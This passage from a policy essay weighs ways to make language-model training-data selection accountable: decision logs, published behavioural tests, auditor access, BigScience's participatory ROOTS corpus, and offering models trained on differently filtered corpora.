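A decision log would contain the reason, if someone wrote the entry at the time. It might record that the team compared cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4, that 3 gave the best average score, and who approved that cutoff. An outsider could then object that the benchmarks contained no test of ordinary conversation. Orr wants to make this kind of challenge possible, and Marin's developers already come close by publishing the hypothesis for each experiment in advance.

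But the loss of personal writing would appear in the log only if someone had measured it. A useful template would therefore have fields for what a change removes, why the team made it, and a random sample of the dropped pages. It should also allow reasons such as "we ran out of time" and "we copied this from another project", which are probably among the most common true answers.

Companies could technically comply with a disclosure rule and still hide a great deal. Shen and colleagues report that after American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since makers were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly bury one important decision under thousands of trivial ones. Limiting the log to changes that shift a kind of text's share of training by more than, say, one percentage point would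 keep it short enough to read. The log reveals more for the effort it takes than the other remedies do, but readers have to trust the people who write it.

### Published tests of a data choice

To find out whether the new cutoff changed the model's character, the team would have to train models on both versions of the corpus, give them the same post-training and compare their behaviour. Small differences take a lot of answers to detect. If a behaviour occurs at a rate of about *p*, the number of answers needed from each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of *d*, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

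$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose the model trained at the old cutoff replies to bereaved users with a list of practical steps 30 per cent of the time, and the new cutoff raises this to 33 per cent. Detecting the change would take about 3,700 answers from each model, which are easy to collect. Allowing for chance differences between training runs is more expensive. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues paid, three runs at each cutoff would cost $210,000, about 2 per cent of IBM's estimated cost for the whole of Granite 3 8B.

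The public would learn more about a model's character from a published result of this kind than from a log. But a change in how the model replies to bereaved people would go unnoticed if nobody thought to test for it, and a result from small models might not hold for a large one. Companies might publish only the reassuring results unless they committed to a list of tests beforehand. Ceron and colleagues also warn that knowing how to change a model's politics could help people mass-produce propaganda. It would make sense to reserve such tests for the few choices that change a corpus most.

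### Confidential access for auditors

An auditor with access to the code, the classifier and the dropped pages could check whether the log was accurate. A random sample of 400 pages, weighted by length, would give the share of any kind of text to within about 5 percentage points, however large the corpus. In the invented example, 47 per cent of the dropped text is personal writing, which an auditor would notice quickly even if the team never had. The auditor would still need the behavioural test, or the authority to order one, to learn whether dropping that text mattered.

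Giving auditors confidential access protects trade secrets better than publication does, but the public then gets a verdict without the evidence. Audits are also hard to staff. Shen and colleagues report that when American regulators sampled food products in 1994, 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the agencies later gave up on random sampling. Government agencies have far fewer experts on AI than on food. Auditors hired by the companies would have a reason to be lenient, and if the state hired them, political pressure would again be a concern. Independent researchers with a legal right of access may be the least bad option.

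Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standard claims that anyone could verify or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same problem applies to data selection, where an auditor can't check a company's statement that it filters "for quality". A log of selection choices would provide definite claims to check, so it should come before auditing.

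### Public participation: the corpus for BLOOM

BigScience is the best-documented attempt to let a large group choose a corpus. Its members built ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus for BLOOM, in an open project coordinated by the company Hugging Face. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report that more than 1,200 people registered and that direct contributions could be traced to 365 of them. Those whose location was known lived in 38 countries. Participants wrote an ethical charter and aimed to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone affected before moving on.

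The choice of languages in ROOTS depended mainly on who took part in the project. Laurençon and colleagues report that participants selected and documented the sources for 62 per cent of the text, partly at events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The remaining 38 per cent came from a web crawl that native speakers helped to filter. For the selected sources, the project built a tool that showed what each cleaning rule removed, so that speakers of the language could object and the team could adjust the rule.

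ROOTS still follows the web closely. It has about 1,322 gigabytes of text in languages grouped under Eurasia, roughly 3,300 times the 0.4 gigabytes in those grouped under Africa. Participants could choose to include a language, but they couldn't supply text that nobody had put online. They included the web crawl partly because leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with earlier models, so even with their own charter they felt bound by what other developers had done.

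The process was also slow and depended on goodwill, since most participants were volunteers. When seeking consensus conflicted with deadlines, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues admit that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. Only 24 people answered a closing survey; most had a background in computer science, and some complained about the dominance of English. BigScience replaced a small team with a much larger and more international one, but its members were unelected and, because joining took time and skill, not representative of the public.

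ROOTS gave outsiders some ways to contest choices afterwards. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a tool that lets anyone examine the sources and send feedback, while access to the full corpus stays controlled. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the builders kept sources separate until the final stages of processing so that they could trace each one. They also invited researchers to apply for full access.

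In the invented example, participants with a display like BigScience's would have seen the diaries being removed before training began. Some would have objected, and others would have preferred the higher test scores. Participation can reveal this disagreement, which a log written by like-minded colleagues probably wouldn't, but somebody still has to settle it. A commercial lab could adopt the easiest part of the idea by showing a few hundred dropped pages to a varied panel of readers before it fixes a cutoff.

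### Models with different corpora

People could choose among models trained on different corpora instead of agreeing on one good corpus. A lab that kept the cutoff at 2 might offer a model that did worse on exams but was more pleasant to talk to. No official would have to judge anyone's reasons, and each team's taste would affect fewer people. But comparing two labs' models would reveal little about the effect of the cutoff, because the models differ in many other ways.

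Data selection now varies less than the number of companies suggests. Teams borrow each other's filters, and if most of them adopt the same educational classifier, a user who switches assistants will get a model trained on data selected with the same judgement about diaries. To choose between corpora, users would also need developers to disclose some of how they differ. Cost is the main obstacle to variety, since few organisations can afford to train a competitive model. BLOOM was possible because France granted the project time on a public supercomputer. Governments that want more variety could pay for open corpora with deliberately different filters, which any lab could use, without funding a rival to the largest models.
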